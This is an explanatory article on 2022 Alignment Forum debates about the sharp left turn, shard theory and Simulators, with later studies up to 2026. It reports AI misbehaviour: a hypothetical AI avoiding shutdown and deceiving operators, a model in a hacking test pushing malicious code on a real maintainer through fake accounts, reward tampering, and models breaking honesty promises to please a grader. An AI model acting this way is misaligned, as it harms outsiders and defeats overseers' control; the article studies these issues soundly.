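# The Alignment Forum, July to December 2022: the sharp left turn, shard theory and Simulators

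## What was the Alignment Forum in 2022, and what was the "sharp left turn"?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for technical writing on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The team that runs LessWrong, an older discussion site about reasoning and AI, opened it in 2018. Anyone can read the Forum, but only approved members can post there directly. Each Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. In 2022, much of the field's theoretical argument took place in these posts and the long comment threads under them.

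Readers of the posts need some machine-learning vocabulary. Developers of a language model start with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Both usually rely on gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal settings in small steps to improve the result. A policy is the trained network seen as a rule that maps situations to actions. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

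The main events of the half year, with one post from June that set off much of the discussion, were these:

- 15 June 2022: Nate Soares posts "A central AI alignment problem", on the sharp left turn. His institute reposts it on 4 July, and his critique of other research plans follows on 12 July.
- 14 July: Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, begin a series on how training shapes what a system wants. Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" appears on 25 July.
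- 2 September: the pseudonymous writer janus posts "Simulators", on what kind of thing a text predictor is.
- 14 September: Anthropic researchers publish "Toy Models of Superposition", on how networks store information.
- 11 November: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy.
- 30 November: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 3 December: Redwood Research posts "Causal scrubbing", a way to test explanations of a network's workings. A paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on finding a model's latent knowledge follows on 7 December.

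The FTX collapse mattered because the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for the Future Fund, a grantmaker with AI risk among its main causes. The fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million across all causes by September. It also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. FTX's creditors might also try to reclaim grants that had already been paid. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, decided to return the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent body.

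### Soares's argument

Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had worked on alignment longer than almost anyone. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted that some team would eventually build an AI whose abilities generalize far beyond its training, enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. Nobody would have to train it for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He argued that its alignment would, at the same moment, prove shallow and fail to generalize. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page similarly defines the term as abilities generalizing across many domains while the alignment properties of earlier stages do not.

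Soares argued that abilities carry over so well because very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. He compared these lessons to arithmetic, where a few simple laws explain countless separate facts about counting and dividing apples. For example, a system that has learned in a video game to drop a belief when the evidence goes against it has learned something that also works in a laboratory. Soares described competence as an attractor, meaning that many different training histories lead to it.

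Soares argued that goals have no such valley, because good reasoning does not determine what goal it serves. He called the goal a free parameter. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier that June, arguing that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But if a goal matches the intended one on every training task and differs only elsewhere, it produces no error for training to correct.

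The last step concerns the safeguards that developers have trained in. An AI with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run. Soares expected that once a system could work this out, its reasoning would override its trained habit of accepting shutdown.

He illustrated this with a fictional lab called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many games and simulated worlds and finds them easy to direct with objectives stated in English. The lab trains them to let designated characters remove them from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. The systems answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer anything else, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. When one system then takes the sharp left turn, the training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because it taught accurate thinking. But the training to accept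 shutdown fails, and the system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that helps.

Soares meant general intelligence of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He did not mean that the AI would have to rewrite its own code, and he noted that humans outstrip every other animal even though they cannot redesign their brains.

Soares's argument depends largely on where an AI's new abilities come from. In his July follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he had an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar object that if developers can judge outcomes well, every training update should make the system a little more capable and a little better aligned. Soares replied that many of the gains would come from outside the updates. Most of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks, while their genes have hardly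 changed. An AI that learns in a comparable way could pick up abilities that no training step supplied, with no matching correction to its goals. He saw the same problem in plans to train a second system to report what the first one knows, because its reports might stop making sense just as the first system began to invent its own concepts.

### Does human evolution support the prediction?

Soares relied heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its relatives. It did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough while humans could not reason about fitness. Humans now understand the concept but have not adopted it as their aim. They invented condoms, and they still enjoy good food for its own sake. Soares also used this history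 to argue that the change could be sharp, because one new species broke the animal kingdom's records for speed, altitude and cargo in a very short stretch of evolutionary time.

Pope attacked the analogy twice. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an August 2022 post in the shard theory series, he pointed out that evolution never trained human values directly. It selected genomes, which build brains that then learn. He argued that training an AI is more like how a person learns within one lifetime, as rewards such as sweet tastes and social approval shape what they come to care about.

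In April 2023, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argued that humans rose so quickly because they escaped a bottleneck specific to biology. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but nearly all of it dies with them, and selection changes the gene pool only slightly each generation. Humans got around this bottleneck when they began to pass knowledge on through culture. Pope argued that AI developers have no similar bottleneck to remove, because language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk. The essay won a first prize in a 2023 contest for arguments about AI risk, run by another funder, Open Philanthropy.

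Pope's explanation weakens the case for a sudden jump more than it weakens the claim about goals, which Soares also supported by arguing that nothing pulls a system's goals towards the intended ones. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks that Pope explained only part of human progress. Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he argues that science takes more than passing ideas on, because people also have to judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones that survive. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although they had no new data and nobody retrained them. He reserves the name "sharp left turn" for the arrival of AI that can do this in any field, and he would bet on a transition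 more gradual than a single training run.

Byrnes replaces natural selection with a fictional demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. She gives them a capacity to learn and a set of sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, and tests them in the Africa of the time. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress appetite. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that evolution did rather well, since humans are numerous and most still want children. Byrnes replies that nobody can say whether Ev ought to be pleased, because several different intentions would have led her to the same design. He concludes that she would be surprised, because humans kept giving themselves options that she had never tested.

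### Would anyone see it coming, and which generalizes further?

To make the scenario easier to argue about, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind separated it into three claims in the first part of *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (August 2022): that an AI's abilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques which used to work will fail during the transition, and that humans will be unable to step in. They did not require the abilities to arrive all at once or in an abrupt jump, and Pope's objection bears mostly on this optional part. A slow transition could still defeat the old techniques, though people would have more time to notice. In the second part, published that November, they considered a more hopeful possibility, in which a system that has the right goals before the transition uses its growing abilities to protect them.

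In *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* (September 2022), Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda considered whether there would be any warning. Researchers had reported that some abilities of language models appear suddenly once the models reach a certain size. Perez and Nanda observed that much of this suddenness depends on how the ability is scored. If a test counts only fully correct answers, the score can stay near zero and then jump, while the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer often rises smoothly over the same range. A lab that tracks this probability could get advance warning if it knows which ability to track. The method provides little information about goals, and Soares expected measurements of those to look good right up to the turn.

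Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, and Pope has made a similar argument. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes making even though he has no idea how to do it. If an AI can learn human preferences at all, it can learn preferences about things that nobody can yet do, so its understanding of what people want could extend well beyond its abilities.

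The disagreement is about what motives training instills. Millidge's argument works if training gives the AI a motive to be helpful that survives new ideas and new options. Soares denied that it would do so by default. Byrnes thinks the optimists have a strong case as long as humans check each step, which was how people used language models when he wrote. He leans pessimistic about an AI that works things out alone for long periods and so keeps changing its understanding of the world, but he does not regard that case as hopeless.

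### The evidence of 2026

Soares said in advance that he would learn very little from a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he wrote, but that is no reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to give up its hunger once it understands genetic fitness. He expected scores on such moral tests to improve and to create a false sense of security. He conceded that this made his view awkward to test, and that people who doubted it might go on doubting until it was too late. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say which levels. The difficulty of testing his view is a real weakness in the argument, even though he acknowledged it.

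One study from January 2026 bears on the picture of a capable AI in steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has high bias, and one whose wrong answers scatter has high variance. The researchers called the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 for perfectly consistent failure to 1 for purely random failure. They measured it in Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety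 questionnaires.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their failures became. This held even when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' failures were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they tended to be more erratic, though that trend was noisy.

A toy experiment in the same paper comes closest to Soares's question. The team trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. This is nearly the reverse of what Soares feared.

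It is still weak evidence against Soares. He worried that a model would learn a different goal that fitted the training data just as well, and these networks had little chance to do that because they copied an algorithm with a single, fully specified objective. Hägele and colleagues expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Their incoherence score also measures how a model's failures are distributed, not how often it fails. The models they tested were much less capable than the best models available by the end of 2026.

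An incident in July 2026 seems at first to support Soares. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise.

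During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that belief mattered by replaying the episode without internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three runs out of 25.

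The model gives the right answer to a moral question but does the opposite while working, which illustrates why Soares was not reassured by such answers. But he made a more specific prediction: alignment that had held up would fail as capabilities increased sharply, and the system would pursue its own goals. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a more ordinary cause. Training may have favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its assigned task, since every faulty argument they catalogued supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm this.

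The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. It rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

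Anthropic's falling numbers would be evidence against Soares's view if they showed alignment keeping pace with ability, but the researchers could not tell whether the later models were better aligned or just better at spotting an alignment test. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs.

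## Does training with reward produce an AI that wants reward?

Soares argued that good reasoning does not determine which goal an AI ends up with. Many people in 2022 nevertheless expected an AI trained by reinforcement learning to want reward. They thought a clever enough system would then take control of whatever produces its score and keep the number high, a failure known as wireheading. In July 2022 Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that they misunderstood what reward does.

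### How reward changes a network

Turner's argument is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. After the network acts, the algorithm works out how to change each of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make that action more likely. It then multiplies the change by the reward:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)

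Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, and stores one number for each, a and b. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, so the probability of A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Initially, A has a probability of 0.60, and the policy chooses it and earns a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for a and −0.40 for b. With a step size of 0.5, a rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.20 and b falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of A to about 0.69. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.77, a reward of zero would have left it unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.50.

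The training program applied the reward from outside, as a multiplier. The policy is now more likely to choose A, but nothing in the calculation gave it a representation of reward, let alone a desire for it. Turner said that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The first version of his essay went further, saying that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He corrected this in November 2022 because policy-gradient updates do not always work that way, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

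He illustrated the idea with a robot that collects trash. A person presses a button to reward the robot each time it puts something in the bin. While it works, the robot's network is mostly processing trash, bins and the movements of its arm, so training builds rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that the button drives its training. Turner asked why it would press the button itself. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, but its training has never given it a reason to care about that. It could also foresee that a robot hooked on the button would stop collecting trash, which is a reason not to press it. Pope, in a remark Turner included as a footnote, thought the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change its values. An AI that seized the button for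 that reason would also be dangerous.

Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without having an explicit concept of reward. He did not rule out such agents. If an agent already acts on thoughts like "this will be rewarding", training can strengthen those thoughts. He believed that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected advanced AI systems to care about it weakly, as a secondary aim.

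Textbooks seem to promise something stronger, because they contain proofs that certain algorithms end up with the policy that collects the most reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state the agent could be in. It repeatedly recalculates each entry from the states that the agent can reach next:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

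Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A large reward far away raises the value of the states next to it, then of their neighbours, until the agent heads for the reward from wherever it starts. In Turner's example, someone who learned this way would end up travelling to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug. People do not learn like this, and a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the robot never tries the button, it never receives the reward that would teach it to press. Turner concluded that the theorems do not apply to realistic systems "even in spirit".

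In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from experience. These include PPO, an algorithm that developers have often used on language models. The robot story is much less reassuring about an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because reward is built into the way it chooses.

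### Shard theory

In September 2022, Pope and Turner posted "The shard theory of human values", which proposes what becomes the goal if reward does not. They began with people because humans are the one known case of general intelligence that ends up with values. A shard is a set of learned computations, activated by context, that steers decisions towards something reinforced in the past.

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the detailed wiring of the cortex starts out roughly random. The second is that the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, much as a language model does in pretraining. The third is that it also does reinforcement learning, driven by fairly simple reward circuits that genes specify. Genes can wire a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but Pope and Turner doubted that genes could wire one that responds to the idea of a friend,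 because each brain has to learn that concept and may store it differently.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain had just done. At first this produces little more than a reflex to grab juice in front of the baby's face. As the baby learns more about the world, the same computations begin to respond to juice that the baby only predicts, such as a carton in the next room. Eventually the child can consider a plan, foresee that it leads to juice, and become more inclined to carry it out. Pope and Turner described this as the juice shard "bidding" for the plan. If the plan involves climbing on the kitchen counter, another shard, such as one that formed around a parent's approval, can bid against it. By then the child is pursuing juice, and may never think about the reward signal that started the process.

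Shard theory predicts that values will be strong in some situations and weak in others, because shards respond to situations like the ones that formed them. Someone who learned to help people face to face should feel a strong urge to help a child drowning in front of them and a weak urge to help distant children they know of only through a statistic, even if they believe that all the children matter equally. People do behave like this, but other accounts of moral psychology also predict it, so it is only mild evidence for shard theory.

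Turner applied shard theory to AI in October 2022, using an old MIRI puzzle about how to build an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the world. MIRI had picked diamond because it is easy to specify physically. Turner aimed for something easier, an AI that would make a lot of diamonds. His plan was to pretrain a model, teach it basic skills by having it imitate people, and then reward it for reaching diamonds in many different settings, so that its decisions would come to depend on the concept "diamond". The tasks would get harder until the AI had to plan. Turner hoped that by the time the AI understood its own training, it would care enough about diamonds to protect that value from later changes.

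That month, Soares replied that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that steers towards diamonds and never learns to think. If the trainers added tasks that require thought, he argued, the rewards would also promote other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The interest in diamonds might also split into interests in glitter, in stones cut a certain way, or in being near diamonds.

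Soares also asked what would happen when the AI reflected on its conflicting shards. A person may greatly enjoy mocking political opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. Similarly, an AI with a diamond shard among many others might settle on a goal that doesn't involve diamonds. This is his hardest objection to answer, because Turner's plan gave the AI a reason to guard its values but said little about which of them would prevail. How much that matters depends partly on the aim. Turner would have been content with an AI that valued diamonds among other things, but MIRI posed the puzzle to find out how to aim a mind at one chosen goal. Soares thought even partial success would teach little about that.

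### Objections to the theory

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, raised the most important objection to Turner's essay in its comments. He agreed that trained policies are probably not pure maximizers of anything. But he argued that training should come to favour policies that choose the actions they expect to be rewarded, because once a system understands the world well, such policies will tend to outscore those that try to do the task.

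The essay already contained a reply to arguments from selection. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours seeking reward. This holds only while all three lead to the same behaviour. Christiano's point applies when they don't, for example when a test suite misses a bug and a policy that aims at the score can exploit it. Which side is right about a real system therefore depends on how often such cases arise in its training, and on whether the system has any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen.

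Later writers have tried to keep both ideas. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) takes up the behavioral selection model, a framework from December 2025. The model describes an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through selection. Its example of a cognitive pattern is Turner's rule for grabbing trash.

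Evan Hubinger objected that the main point was not new. "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper that he led, had already distinguished the objective that training selects for from the one the trained system pursues. Turner claimed to go further. He denied that reward expresses a goal at all, even one that the AI might fail to adopt, and described it as a schedule for reinforcing behaviour. That changes how a developer might think about designing rewards, but on either view, nobody can tell what an AI's goals are from its reward function.

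The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory's account of human values. Twin and adoption studies find that differences in traits such as religiosity and political attitudes are partly heritable, and that growing up in the same home often has a surprisingly small effect. Miller took this as evidence against a theory in which values come from each person's history of reward. A defender can answer that genes also shape the reward circuits. A child who finds praise unusually rewarding will form different shards from a sibling who does not, so values could be both learned and heritable. This answer is reasonable, but it makes shard theory harder to test, because the theory can then fit almost any degree of heritability.

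In December 2022 the researcher Lawrence Chan set out the theory's commitments in "Shard Theory in Nine Theses". The modest theses include the claims that agents are well described as collections of shards, that shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, and that the reward function is a poor description of what the agent is after. Others are much bolder, such as the claims that the order of training matters a great deal to an agent's values while its architecture matters little, and that developers can reliably shape the final values by changing the schedule of rewards. One can accept Turner's point about reward and reject these bolder claims. They are also in tension with each other, because the more the result depends on the exact course of training, the more closely developers must control that course.

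Another of the bold theses was that goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but is not the intended one, is not a problem for alignment. A well-known experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues makes this hard to accept. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. Turner was right that such an agent need not want reward, but this one had also failed to learn the intended goal of getting the coin.

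### What later language models did

By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning were often cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He replied that "reward hacking", the usual name for this behaviour, covers two things. Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a test. Reward optimization means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly all the known cases were specification gaming, and his essay had been about reward optimization.

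Turner's best evidence was "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", a 2024 Anthropic experiment. Carson Denison and colleagues first trained Claude on tasks it could game in simple ways, such as echoing a user's political views, then on tasks that invited more blatant cheating. Finally, they gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model was not determined to tamper with its reward function. It is weaker evidence on whether a model might leave the reward function alone but still choose its actions by the reward it expects, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had good data on that.

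He also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew what reward was. Language models are pretrained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. For this and other reasons, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

He still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce an AI that seeks reward. He would count a system as a counterexample only if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. This test is narrower than his 2022 definition, which required only that the system choose reward over the task.

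The missing data arrived in July 2026. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project of the safety organization Apollo Research with OpenAI, looked at how models respond to beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically when the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership likes single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was:

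gap = rate of double quotes when the grader likes them − rate when the leadership likes them

The researchers had to describe two parties whose tastes conflicted, because in early trials they described only one party's taste at a time and the models assumed that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership would want to comply. The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

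They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions on average sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little during training when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

In the most striking test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards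 task completion barely changed its behavior, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise far more often.

These results count against Turner's claim that systems trained in this way will not come to care much about reward. The late versions adjusted their behavior to what they believed would score well, even against their developers' wishes. One transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, comes close to Turner's test. The user asked for an odd number, the model saw information suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones, and it disregarded the user's request. But the study does not meet the conditions of Turner's prediction. In the promise test the grader was rewarding the task itself, and the main measurements did not test for tampering. The method also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something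 else. The results do not contradict Turner's account of how reward works, since he always allowed that training could strengthen thoughts about reward if a model had them.

There is some direct evidence that models internally represent a grader during training. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

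The effect may not be general. The pseudonymous vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a student project on a course for AI safety engineers. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the shift towards the grader. One project on a different model cannot overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to cause the shift.

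Varied training might also be needed. Turner noted in 2022 that if an AI trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own narrow skills, while thoughts about reward could be strengthened by all of them. *Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model. In the model, enough variety always lets reward-seeking reasoning win out, but the rarer that reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

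Two papers from late 2026 put the selection argument itself into numbers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is as:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and score ÷ average score

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and score 0.7 on average, while the other half average 0.5. If the next round contains each kind of answer in proportion to its total score, the confident share rises from 50% to about 58%, even though nobody rewarded confidence. One of the paper's experiments rewarded a small artificial policy only for the quality of its actions. The actions also had a second trait that did not affect reward, and the experimenters varied how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became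 more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicts. This is Turner's point about the red object, and it applies to reward-seeking as much as to any other trait that accompanies high scores.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader method called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, confirmed that it works on several models and training set-ups. The method predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This supports Christiano's side of the argument in the case of the broad training that language models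 now receive, and weakens Turner's expectation that reward would remain a secondary aim.

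## Is a language model an agent, or a simulator of agents?

Turner and his critics were arguing about systems trained with reinforcement learning. But GPT-3, which had impressed many AI researchers since 2020, was only pretrained to predict text. In "Simulators", posted on 2 September 2022, janus asked what kind of thing such a predictor is. Janus did this work at Conjecture, an alignment company, after spending hundreds of hours generating text with GPT-3.

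Alignment writers had inherited their categories largely from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which was written before language models worked well. An agent acts in the world to achieve an objective, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. Janus argued that GPT-3 could behave like any of these without being one. It could write a smuggler's plans and would just as readily write a customs officer who foils them. Despite its broad knowledge, it might answer a question with a popular mistake or more questions, because real texts often continue that way. It followed a command only if obedience was a likely continuation of the text, and nobody had trained it for any particular job.

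### From prediction to simulation

Janus's alternative starts from how pretraining works. A single sentence supplies several exercises, each of which asks for the next token (a word or piece of a word). "The answer is a question" gives:

- The → answer
- The answer → is
- The answer is → a
- The answer is a → question

For each exercise the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty, called log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "a" 70% of the time and with "the" the other 30%. If the network gives "a" a probability of q and "the" the rest, then:

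average penalty = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

If "a" comes next 70% of the time, predicting it with 70% probability gives an average log-loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Predicting 90% gives 0.76, and predicting 50% gives 0.69. If training counted only correct guesses, the best policy would be to guess "a" every time. Log-loss instead rewards a network for matching the frequencies in the data, which includes reproducing people's errors as often as people make them.

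To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It can repeat this for pages. Janus called a model trained to predict the next token a simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra.

Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern every student who sits an exam. A student's failure is not a failure of those laws, and janus thought that people who said GPT had got a question wrong were confusing the two in the same way. A different prompt might have produced a character who got it right, and one user did get a correct answer by telling GPT-3 to simulate a very clever version of itself. A poor score may therefore show only that the prompt produced a character who was bad at the test, and janus warned that researchers would keep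 underestimating these models.

Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limit. The name comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If such agents are possible and their behaviour is predictable, a good enough predictor can simulate them. Better prediction does not in itself make the simulated agents kinder, or more capable, since a model that predicts chess players well must also predict beginners' blunders.

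### Would a predictor try to steer the world?

Janus argued that pretraining gives a model no incentive to make the world's text more repetitive, acquire more computing power, or resist being switched off, as an agent that valued accurate prediction might. The network generates no text during pretraining. It only assigns probabilities to text that people have already written, and its penalty depends on those probabilities, not on any effect its words might have on a reader.

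Janus contrasted this with a type of image generator that is trained to fool a second network. One such generator, trained on anime, always drew characters with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and its training didn't require it to show them, whereas a network trained to predict a fixed text has to predict whatever comes next, including the difficult parts.

The argument also assumes that training produces a network that predicts, and not one with some other aim that happens to predict well. Janus listed this as an open problem. Even if the assumption holds, the simulacra can still be dangerous, because a simulated character can scheme and its words can do harm if somebody acts on them.

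Reinforcement learning removes the central condition, because the model now generates text and the training program scores the result. How far this changes the model depends partly on how strongly developers hold it to its original predictions. A common method subtracts a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, with a weight β. The best policy under that rule is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

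In the comments on "Simulators", janus noted that with β at 1 this amounts to updating the predictor on a piece of evidence, so the result is still a simulator. But Anthropic had used a β of about 0.001, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times. If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01, they stay almost equally likely with β at 1, but at 0.001 the better one becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of this limit, so the formula shows only which way training pushes the model.

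### ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, less than three months after janus's post, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public talk to one trained character for free. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, and said it could admit mistakes and refuse inappropriate requests. Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, called it an "early demo of what's possible", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

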